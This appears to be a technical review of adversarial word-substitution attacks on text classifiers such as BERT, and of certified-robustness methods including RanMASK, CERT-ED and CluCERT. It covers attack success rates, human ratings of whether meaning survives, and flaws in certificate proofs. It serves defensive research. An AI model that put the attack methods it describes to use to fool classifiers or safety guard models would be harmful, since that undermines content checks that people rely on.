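A review can keep its label even when a substituted word means something quite different from the original. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) print a negative review in which TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". People who read the altered review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

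That example comes from a study comparing human and automated attacks. Forty-three participants tried to fool a classifier by changing single words in 170 IMDB reviews, with instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they could see how the prediction had changed. Mozes and colleagues then ran four automated attacks on the same reviews, and other people rated the sentiment of all the resulting reviews.

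Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks on film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, then compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes"). Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 points of error. The average meaning rating was 2.11.

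The table combines the two studies. The first two columns of results are from Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the last two are from Mozes and colleagues:

| Who changed the words | Right label, short texts | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Sentiment kept, classifier fooled | Sentiment kept, classifier not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 88.8% | – | – | – |
| Genetic attack, Jia and colleagues' version | 84.2% | 2.67 | 86% | 98% |
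| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 93% | 100% (one text) |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | – | – |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 82% | – |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 82% | 97% |
| People | – | – | 58% | 90% |

The genetic attack in the second row is the closest of these to the certified sets of Jia and colleagues. Readers labelled its short texts almost as well as unaltered ones. Its meaning score of 2.67 was the best of the nine attacks, but still falls between "somehow" and "almost".

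The last row is surprising because people presumably know more about synonyms than TextFooler does. But they were trying to fool a classifier that is right about 94% of the time, and one way to change its answer is to change the review's meaning. When they failed to fool it, 90% of their reviews kept the original sentiment. The genetic attack shows a smaller gap: 86% of its texts kept the original sentiment when they fooled the classifier, compared with 98% when they didn't. Texts that fool a classifier are therefore a biased sample of the texts an attacker could produce, because their sentiment is more likely to have changed.

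*PromptRobust* (2023), which tests altered instructions to large language models, reports a more favourable result. The researchers tuned their attacks to preserve meaning, then asked five volunteers whether each of 100 altered prompts meant the same as the original, and the volunteers accepted at least 85% of them. Careful settings evidently help, though the panel was small and some of the attacks changed letters instead of words.

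### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked about individual substitutions. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG News and short Yelp reviews, and collected 100 swaps per attack as bare word pairs and another 100 with the surrounding text, in an 11-word window. Mechanical Turk workers said how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The table gives the share of swaps with an average rating above 5:

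| Attack | Source of substitutes | Word pair alone | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 counter-fitted neighbours, cosine at least 0.5 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | 0% | 3% |

PWWS's ratings drop the most when raters see the context, as one would expect from wrong-sense substitutions. A WordNet synonym can look reasonable next to the original word but not match the sense used in the sentence. BERT's substitutes, by contrast, fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, since "bad" fits in most places where "good" does.

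Ratings like these depend heavily on how people understand the task. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation and test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". The same problem arose in certification research when Casadio and colleagues had two evaluators check altered sentences, and only one counted spelling mistakes as grammatical errors.

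Most altered texts contain several swaps, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them are acceptable. They call an altered text valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap is valid with probability p, independently of the others, then a text with n swaps is valid with probability pⁿ. Averaging over the texts an attack produces gives

share of valid texts ≈ a₁p + a₂p² + a₃p³ + …,

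where aₙ is the share of texts with n swaps. The probability falls quickly:

| Swaps in the text | p = 0.13 (PWWS) | p = 0.24 (TextFooler) | p = 0.9 (a much better list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 24% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.08% | 59% |

Using the actual numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. They therefore conclude that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning. Most of TextFooler's 4% must come from texts with one or two swaps, because a text with three has only a 1.4% chance of being valid.

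Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps in a text are not independent, but they expect the true share of valid texts to be even lower than the estimate. They assume that people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even when each change is acceptable by itself. This seems right, and pⁿ leaves out this accumulation. They also note that every attack except PWWS is built to make its final swap as mild as possible, but this argument is less convincing. In a text with one swap, that swap is also the final one, so it should be better than average, and such texts contribute much of the 4%. Good swaps may also cluster in texts that are easy to paraphrase, which would raise the share of valid texts above the estimate.

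The 4% is consistent with 93% of TextFooler's reviews keeping their sentiment. Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" makes a text invalid under Hauser and colleagues' rule, but it did not change how readers labelled the review.

### Checking the lists against WordNet

Chiang and Lee used a dictionary instead of raters, which let them check far more swaps. They took 4,140 AG News texts that BERT misclassified after PWWS replaced some of the words, 26,600 in total. A program identified the WordNet sense of each original word in its sentence. The new word was a synonym in that sense for 20.2% of the swaps, a synonym only in some other sense for 75.4%, and a different form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", for about 3.8%.

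PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, so almost all the failures come from ignoring the word's sense in context. The 75.4% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the program that identifies senses can be wrong and a synonym from a neighbouring sense may be harmless.

Counter-fitted neighbours matter more for certification, because most certified sets use them. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and generated 30 candidates for each of them in three ways. On average, the 30 candidates consisted of:

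| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Opposites | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting kept out the opposites that WordNet lists, as intended. But the 30 neighbours include a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five. Jia and colleagues use the eight nearest of these 30, so their sets can't include such a synonym for more words than that. The eight probably contain a larger share of near-synonyms, since the worst candidates tend to be further away.

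Some of the 27 "other words" may be acceptable substitutes, but Chiang and Lee did not have people rate them. They argue that a valid substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym, and the examples they print are mostly unrelated to the original word. Human raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context, a much higher share than one would expect if only right-sense synonyms were acceptable. TextFooler also filters its candidates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the WordNet test is probably stricter than most readers. Chiang and Lee also point out that it can be too lenient, because a synonym in the right sense may still not fit the words around it.

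Researchers who study lexical substitution, the task of finding a replacement for a word in a particular sentence, use readers' choices as the standard. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes a survey in which people chose the best replacement from suggestions by human annotators and two programs. In half of the tasks, they could not see the original word. Large language models can also suggest substitutes that suit the sentence. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people and GPT-4 both rated an attack that uses such substitutes clearly higher than earlier attacks. Better lists of substitutes could be used directly in a product set, but they would still cover only one word at a time.

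### Whether stricter thresholds help

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds. Workers rated pairs of words, and the average rating rose with the cosine similarity of the counter-fitted vectors, which led to a minimum of 0.9. With that in place, Morris and colleagues generated texts at five thresholds for whole-text similarity and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning survived. They then gave TextFooler both thresholds and a grammar checker:

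| Dataset | Meaning, before (1 to 5) | Meaning, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack success rate also fell from about 95% to 7.2% on SNLI and to 14.8% on MNLI, a similar dataset. BERT is much harder to fool with substitutes that people accept, although some attacks that use them still succeed.

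The word threshold reduces attack success more than the whole-text check does. On IMDB, success rose back to 87.1% without the word threshold, compared with 45.0% without the whole-text check. A product set can include a threshold for each word but not one for the whole text, so certified sets could adopt the more useful of the two. Their current thresholds are looser, such as the cosine of 0.8 that Ye and colleagues use.

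A higher threshold doesn't remove every kind of bad substitute. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, using a score that is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
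| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A threshold removes opposites and random words but lets most wrong-sense synonyms through. The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word are usually closer to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore leaves more swaps like "recommends" for "recommend", which keep the meaning but break the grammar. Chiang and Lee noticed many of these in the output of the stricter TextFooler. The grammar checker should have stopped them, but when Chiang and Lee added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms to error-free news texts, it reported only 0.97 errors per text.

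Hauser and colleagues found a strong correlation between cosine similarity and human approval, which seems to conflict with the score of 0.627. This is probably because their swaps included many unrelated words from the BERT-based attacks, which cosine similarity is good at detecting. They also found that requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 excludes many swaps that people accept.

### More swaps, less meaning

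In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants found texts less clear and more suspicious as the number of changed words rose, and they gave lower scores for preserving the original's meaning. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether participants chose the right label. Mozes and colleagues found that texts read less naturally as the share of changed words increased (r = −0.31).

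This is the most direct human evidence that meaning drift accumulates across positions, and it again suggests that sentiment labels are less sensitive. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared different texts rather than adding changes to the same text. An attack that flips a prediction with one swap needs a word with a strong effect, while an attack with ten swaps can use milder words, so the comparison could hide some of the harm that more swaps do to the labels. The texts also had at most 50 words, and in long reviews a certified set with no limit on the number of swaps allows far more changes than any of these attacks made.

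*Double Perturbation*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether a synonym swap stays harmless after other words have changed. They took 100 cases in which their search had altered a test sentence so that a single synonym swap flipped the classifier's prediction. Annotators labelled the sentiment before and after that swap, both in the test sentence and in the altered one. The label stayed the same for 85% of the test sentences but only 71% of the altered sentences. The paper calls this "semantic similarity", but unchanged sentiment is a weaker requirement than unchanged meaning.

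These swaps are especially relevant because they came from the synonym list that Jia and colleagues used for certified training. In 15% of the test sentences, one swap from that list changed the annotators' label. The true rate for the list is probably lower, since the search chose pairs that the classifier scored very differently, and annotators may also disagree about the same sentence. The drop to 71% is consistent with swaps interacting with their context. But the search also looked for sentences on which the classifier was close to changing its prediction, and people may find those harder to label too.

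### From altered texts to product sets

Bouri and colleagues still present the product of nearest-neighbour lists, in 2026, as a way to preserve "semantic consistency". A simple calculation shows how good the lists would have to be. Take 33 positions with nine options each, counting the original word, which is about enough to produce the 10^31 variants of the median IMDB review. Suppose one option in nine is a bad substitute. The share of sentences that contain no bad word is then

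(8/9)^33 ≈ 0.02.

Only 2% of the sentences in the set contain no bad words, and the average sentence contains 3.7. Unlike the estimate for attacks, this calculation doesn't require the assumption that swaps are independent, because in a product set they are independent by definition.

A count budget greatly raises the share of sentences with no bad word, to 67% if at most three of the 33 words may change. Without a budget, the share is tiny if the lists are as poor as TextFooler's swaps. With two acceptable substitutes out of eight, plus the original word, it is (3/9)^33, or about 2 × 10^−16.

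One bad substitute in eight is close to the 15% in *Double Perturbation*, so 2% is a reasonable illustration, but nobody has measured this share for a real certified set. The published ratings are probably too pessimistic for such a set, because TextFooler and PWWS use looser lists than Jia and colleagues do, and attacks select swaps that confuse the classifier. Hauser and colleagues found that attacks favour less similar words and often rare ones. On AG News, the typical word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 times for the typical replacement.

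A bad word also doesn't necessarily change the label, as "neatest" showed. But a sentence without bad words can still drift.

### Anchored and chained substitution compared

TextFooler and PWWS replace each word at most once, with a substitute for the original word. Most of the bad swaps found by raters or WordNet checks in these studies are therefore a single step from the original word, not the result of a synonym chain, so anchoring would not have prevented them.

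None of these studies had people rate texts from anchored and chained versions of the same attack. Hauser and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, though they measured attack success instead of meaning. They made TextFooler's whole-text check use the original as its reference instead of the previous version, and kept the minimum similarity the same:

| Whole-text check in TextFooler | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
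|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

Checking against the previous version blocked almost no attacks, while checking against the original with the same threshold stopped most attacks on AG News and almost half of those on Yelp. Anchoring a whole-text limit to the original can clearly make it much stricter. But the word substitutes were anchored in all three rows, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of anchoring the word lists.

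Dyrmishi and colleagues included one attack with chained word lists, the Improved Genetic Algorithm, and the anchored version by Jia and colleagues. In TextAttack's published settings, the chained attack compares each new word with the current one and can replace the word at a position up to five times.

| Rating by Dyrmishi and colleagues | Anchored | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | 2.67 | 2.58 |
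| Clarity (1 to 4) | 3.06 | 2.70 |
| Right label | 84.2% | 87.5% |

The anchored attack did slightly better on meaning and clearly better on clarity, but worse on labels. Anchoring may not have caused any of these differences. The chained attack considers 50 neighbours instead of eight and has no language-model filter, and the missing filter alone could explain its lower clarity. With roughly 210 labels per attack, sampling error could explain the 3.3-point gap in labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how often the chained attack replaced the same word twice, so many of its texts may contain no chain.

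## What a certificate demands when meaning has changed inside the set

Bad substitutes in a set make a certificate harder to get, but they don't make it false. If a classifier gives every sentence in a set the same label, it also gives that label to every sentence in any subset. A researcher who later removes "murdered" from the substitutes for "shot" therefore doesn't need to certify the review again.

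The extra sentences can, however, make the certificate guarantee a mistake. Write h(x′) for the label a careful reader would give sentence x′, and f(x′) for the classifier's label. If the classifier gets the original text x right, the certificate proves that

f(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in the set.

A user wants the classifier's prediction f(x′) to match the correct label h(x′), but a certificate guarantees only that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the substitution set. If the classifier labels the original text x correctly, the certificate therefore proves that it is right wherever the correct label has stayed the same and wrong wherever it has changed.

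### A mild review with a negative variant

Suppose a review describes "a decent film, often amusing if slightly slow". The lists allow "passable" for "decent", "sometimes" for "often", "rather" for "slightly" and "dull" for "slow". Score the verdict so that anything above zero is positive, and say that the original gets +1.1, the first swap costs 0.4 and each of the others costs 0.3. Any three swaps leave the verdict at +0.1 or +0.2. All four bring it to −0.2, for "a passable film, sometimes amusing if rather dull". The anchored set then has 15 positive sentences and one negative one. A classifier could treat it in several ways:

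| Classifier's labels on the set | Correct labels | Certificate? | Counts towards certified accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 15 of 16 | Possible | Yes, if certified |
| All negative | 1 of 16 | Possible | No, because the original is wrong |
| Same as the reader's | 16 of 16 | Impossible | No |

The perfect classifier gets no credit. A search attack would even count its correct answer on the last phrase as a failure, because its prediction changed. The certified classifier mislabels that phrase even when there is no attack and the reviewer really did find the film rather dull.

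The same conflict limits what certified accuracy can mean for a whole test set. Let d be the share of test texts whose sets contain a sentence with a different correct label. A perfect classifier can have a certified accuracy of at most 1 − d. If a classifier's certified accuracy is c, then for at least c + d − 1 of the texts it has a certificate but mislabels some sentence in the set. If d were 30%, the 84.78% that Wang and colleagues reached on IMDB would include such errors for at least 14.78% of the reviews. Nobody has measured d for these sets, so we don't know how much of a high score comes from texts like these.

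### Training a model to ignore differences

Certified training adjusts the network to improve the worst score in the set. In the example, the negative phrase has the worst score, so training raises that score until the network labels the phrase positive. One way to do this is to make the network treat "slow" and "dull" more alike, or "often" and "sometimes". But the network uses the same weights to read every other review, so it becomes less able to tell these words apart when the difference matters.

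Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this failure on images of handwritten digits. They altered images so that people would read a different digit, while changing each pixel by no more than 0.4, the limit at which a published network had 87% certified accuracy. On 100 images altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with what people now saw only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, even though the proof behind its certificate was correct.

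On the program's images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five networks trained or designed for robustness each agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Pixel distance is a much cruder guide to meaning than a synonym list, so these figures show how the failure works but don't measure how common it is in text.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran the corresponding test on language. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network, with SAFER's random rewording. They then attacked each network with synonyms, to change the prediction without changing the right answer, and with antonyms. The antonym attack replaced one word with its WordNet opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one example, BERT still classified two questions as duplicates after "difference" in one of them was replaced with "sameness".

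The tasks compare pairs of texts, where an opposite usually changes the right answer. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from the other, and QQP and MRPC whether the two are paraphrases:

| Task and network | Synonym attack succeeds, ordinary | Synonym attack succeeds, SAFER | Antonym missed, ordinary | Antonym missed, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
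| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% | 4.2% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% | 3.2% | 67.8% | 77.2% |

In all six cases, networks that resisted synonyms better got worse at noticing antonyms, by 2 to 11 points. This was much smaller than most of the gains against synonyms. Training in smaller batches strengthened both effects. When Chen and colleagues tested negation by adding or removing "not", they found the same trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

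Two details of the set-up affect the numbers. An antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so some of the "missed" antonyms were not mistakes. The synonym lists also came from GloVe vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. If those vectors were not counter-fitted first, some lists will have contained antonyms, and the networks will have been trained directly to ignore them.

How often a model misses antonyms also depends on the training method. A2T, which trains on synonym attacks instead of random rewordings, left BERT slightly better at noticing antonyms on MNLI (56.5% missed) and clearly better on QQP (36.3%), but gave less protection against synonyms. Chen and colleagues' "balanced" training moves the network's internal representation of a text closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. This method provides no certificate, but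 on MNLI it cut the share of antonyms BERT missed to 34.3%, while synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time.

Ordinary test scores do not show any of this. SAFER training changed BERT's accuracy on unaltered MNLI and QQP texts by at most 0.2 points. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between examples, which let a network fit its data even when it is robust over sets that are too large.

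### Certificates that allow any word or any edit

RanMASK's certificate covers every replacement word, including opposites. Zeng and colleagues give the positive sentence "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" and show an attack that replaces "intact" with "untouched". A certificate for one changed word must also cover replacing "intact" with "missing", so it guarantees a positive label for a sentence that is now negative.

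Zeng and colleagues address this in their definition of an adversarial example, which excludes any altered text that people would label differently or could not decide how to label. But their certification procedure depends only on how many words have changed. Under their definition, the classifier's mistake on "missing" doesn't count against it, but the classifier can still make that mistake.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, go further and certify against any insertion, deletion or replacement of words. The method resembles RanMASK's vote, but the program deletes words instead of hiding them, each with a fixed probability p, usually 80% to 95%. The certificate covers r edits of any kind if

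p^r ≥ 1 − (winner's share − runner-up's share) / 2.

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9^5 is 0.59 and 0.9^6 is 0.53, the certificate covers five edits. Even a unanimous vote covers only six. The best setting for each dataset gave these results:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 93.3% | 2 |
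| IMDB | 231 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam email) | 228 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 92.1% | 8 |

The case for certificates of this kind is strong. A defender can't choose the attacker's synonym list, and a certificate that holds for any replacement word covers every possible list. Certificates that only allow replacements don't cover a text with even one inserted word, and published attacks do insert words. A spammer also doesn't need to preserve the meaning of each word, only to get the message through.

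Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks, including sentiment analysis, though two edits will rarely turn a 231-word positive review into a negative one. They contrast this with fake news, which classifiers usually detect from features of the whole text. This is an accurate description of the classifiers, but changing one number can still make a true report false.

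They also compare certificates by how many texts each one covers, treating more as better. For IMDB, the median is at least 10^14. By that measure, the anchored sets of Jia and colleagues are far larger, with a median of 10^31, although they allow at most nine options per word. The count does not measure how many of the texts still deserve the original label.

### Removing the bad sentences

Chiang and Lee recommend sense-aware synonym lists. These would remove some bad sentences, but not the one in the mild film review, because every substitute there has roughly the right sense.

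Reducing the budget to R = 3 removes the negative phrase from the set, so a classifier can be both certified and right on every sentence. But training with a small budget may still make a network ignore real differences. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, even networks trained to withstand pixel changes below 0.1 were worse than an ordinary network at detecting when the digit had changed.

Comparing each complete sentence with the original could remove exactly the bad combinations. The remaining set would no longer be a product, but existing proof methods could sometimes handle it in pieces. To exclude the phrase with all four milder words, one can certify four product sets, each keeping a different one of the four original words fixed. Every other variant keeps at least one original word, so it belongs to one of these sets. Interval bound propagation would need eight passes instead of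 two. The method becomes impractical with many bad combinations, since excluding ten separate pairs of words could take 2^10 = 1,024 product sets.

Someone also has to identify the bad combinations. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would place every text closer to all texts with the same correct label than to any text with a different one, so one labelled example per label would be enough to classify a new text by finding the nearest example. An imperfect check can still be useful if it errs towards excluding too much, but then the certificate does not cover some legitimate rewordings.

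### CluCERT's filter on meaning

*CluCERT*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, does check whole texts for meaning. But it checks the random alterations that its smoothed classifier votes on, not the sentences open to an attacker. It works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program hides a random share of those words and fills the gaps with similar words. It does this 1,000 times.
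3. It turns each altered text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and discards every text outside the largest cluster.
4. A large language model labels the rest, and the vote determines how many changed words the certificate covers.

In the experiments, step 3 sets a minimum similarity to the original instead of choosing a cluster. Either way, the certificate allows any replacement word. The paper's opening example is an airline whose response to delays was "thoughtful", which a model classifies as positive. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes the model's answer to "mixed". A certificate at R = 1 would cover this replacement, but it would also cover replacing "thoughtful" with "rude".

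Shortening can also let an attacker alter many positions in the shortened text by changing one word in the full text. That change can affect the ranking, so that a different word drops out and the words after it move up a place.

Discarding samples also undermines the proof. The bound says that changing a few words can shift the vote by at most a certain amount, called D earlier, and the proof counts all the samples. *CluCERT* applies it to the votes that survive the filter. Suppose 100 samples split like this, and an attack with D = 0.1 changes ten of them:

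| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Positive share, all samples | Positive share, larger cluster only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 55 positive | 5 positive, 40 negative | 60% | 100% |
| Altered text | 5 positive, 50 negative | 45 positive | 50% | 9% |

The full vote moves by ten points, as the bound allows. The filtered vote moves by 91 points, because a different cluster is now the largest. Yet the filtered vote on the original text was 100% to 0%, which would easily have been enough for a certificate.

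A fixed filter that evaluates each altered text separately would avoid this, provided that discarded samples still count toward the total but not toward any label. Even then, discarding samples could widen the winning label's lead by removing more votes from the runner-up than from the winner.

The way the program fills the gaps may be a more basic flaw. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word removes its influence, so the filled-in text must depend only on the words left visible. In the paper's examples, though, the replacement is a synonym of the hidden word, such as "travel" for "flights". If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude" and the program hides "rude", it fills the gap with a synonym of "rude".

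The average certificate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, covers 1.16 changed words, which suggests that something is wrong. Taken literally, this means that the model's answer to many problems stays the same whichever word changes, even if that word is a number. If Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more, he has 5, but if "2" becomes "4" he has 7. A model that can do arithmetic shouldn't have a certificate for that problem at R = 1. Such certificates could also arise because *CluCERT*, like RanMASK, replaces the worst-case factor in its bound with an estimate.

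For these reasons its certified figures are better read as scores than as guarantees. They do rank it above two earlier methods, RanMASK and SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill in the masked words:

| Average number of changed words certified | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
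| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The clustering accounts for only 0.07 to 0.13 of a word. The paper also proves that clustering increases the number of certified words whenever it widens the winner's lead, but the proof rounds the increase down to a whole number, which may be zero.

The method does better as a practical defence, and those results don't depend on the proof. On SST-2, it was 91.0% accurate on unaltered texts, and the TextBugger attack succeeded against it 41.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK. It was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise.

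### Certifying paraphrases and sentence vectors

Paraphrases can change word order and length, so no product of word lists contains them all. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) has a language model paraphrase a response, then tests whether a guard model, which judges if responses are safe, gives every paraphrase the same label. It also trains the guard model to be more consistent. The test covers only the sampled paraphrases, so it is not a certificate, and a guard model can pass it by giving every paraphrase the same wrong label.

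Casadio and colleagues produce proofs for boxes drawn around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings. On questions that ask whether a chatbot is human, boxes built from word changes contained 47.7% of 144,500 newly generated variants, while tiny cubes around single sentences contained 2.0%. Training on the word-based boxes raised the share of them that an exact verifier could certify from 11.7% to 45.1%. On a set of medical questions, the best combination of training, boxes and verifier certified 88.4%.

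Because the vector represents the whole sentence, these boxes do not assume that word choices are independent. But they do assume that the generated rewordings keep the original meaning, and that the program producing the vectors places sentences with different meanings far apart. If either assumption is false, a box can have a valid proof and still contain sentences of the wrong class.

Casadio and colleagues reduce the harm by certifying only one class. Their classifier should catch every medical question so that a chatbot does not give medical advice. If a harmless question falls into a certified "medical" box, the chatbot refuses to answer it, which is a nuisance. Certifying boxes of "safe" questions would be riskier, because a dangerous question inside one would certainly get through. The same reasoning could apply to word substitution wherever one kind of error is much worse than the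 other.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, checks for both kinds of failure. The user declares one family of edits that should keep a text's meaning and another that should change it. The certificate limits how far the meaning-preserving edits can move the text's vector, and a separate test requires the measured radius for meaning-changing edits to be larger:

(radius for changed meaning)² − (radius for kept meaning)² > 0.

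An embedding that ignored every difference would fail this test, though it would pass any test that checked only consistency. The condition held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries written to be difficult. Single sentences like those in SST may therefore be hard to certify this way. A proof checker verifies the arithmetic but not that an edit keeps the meaning, which Koomullil lists by name in the certificate as an assumption.
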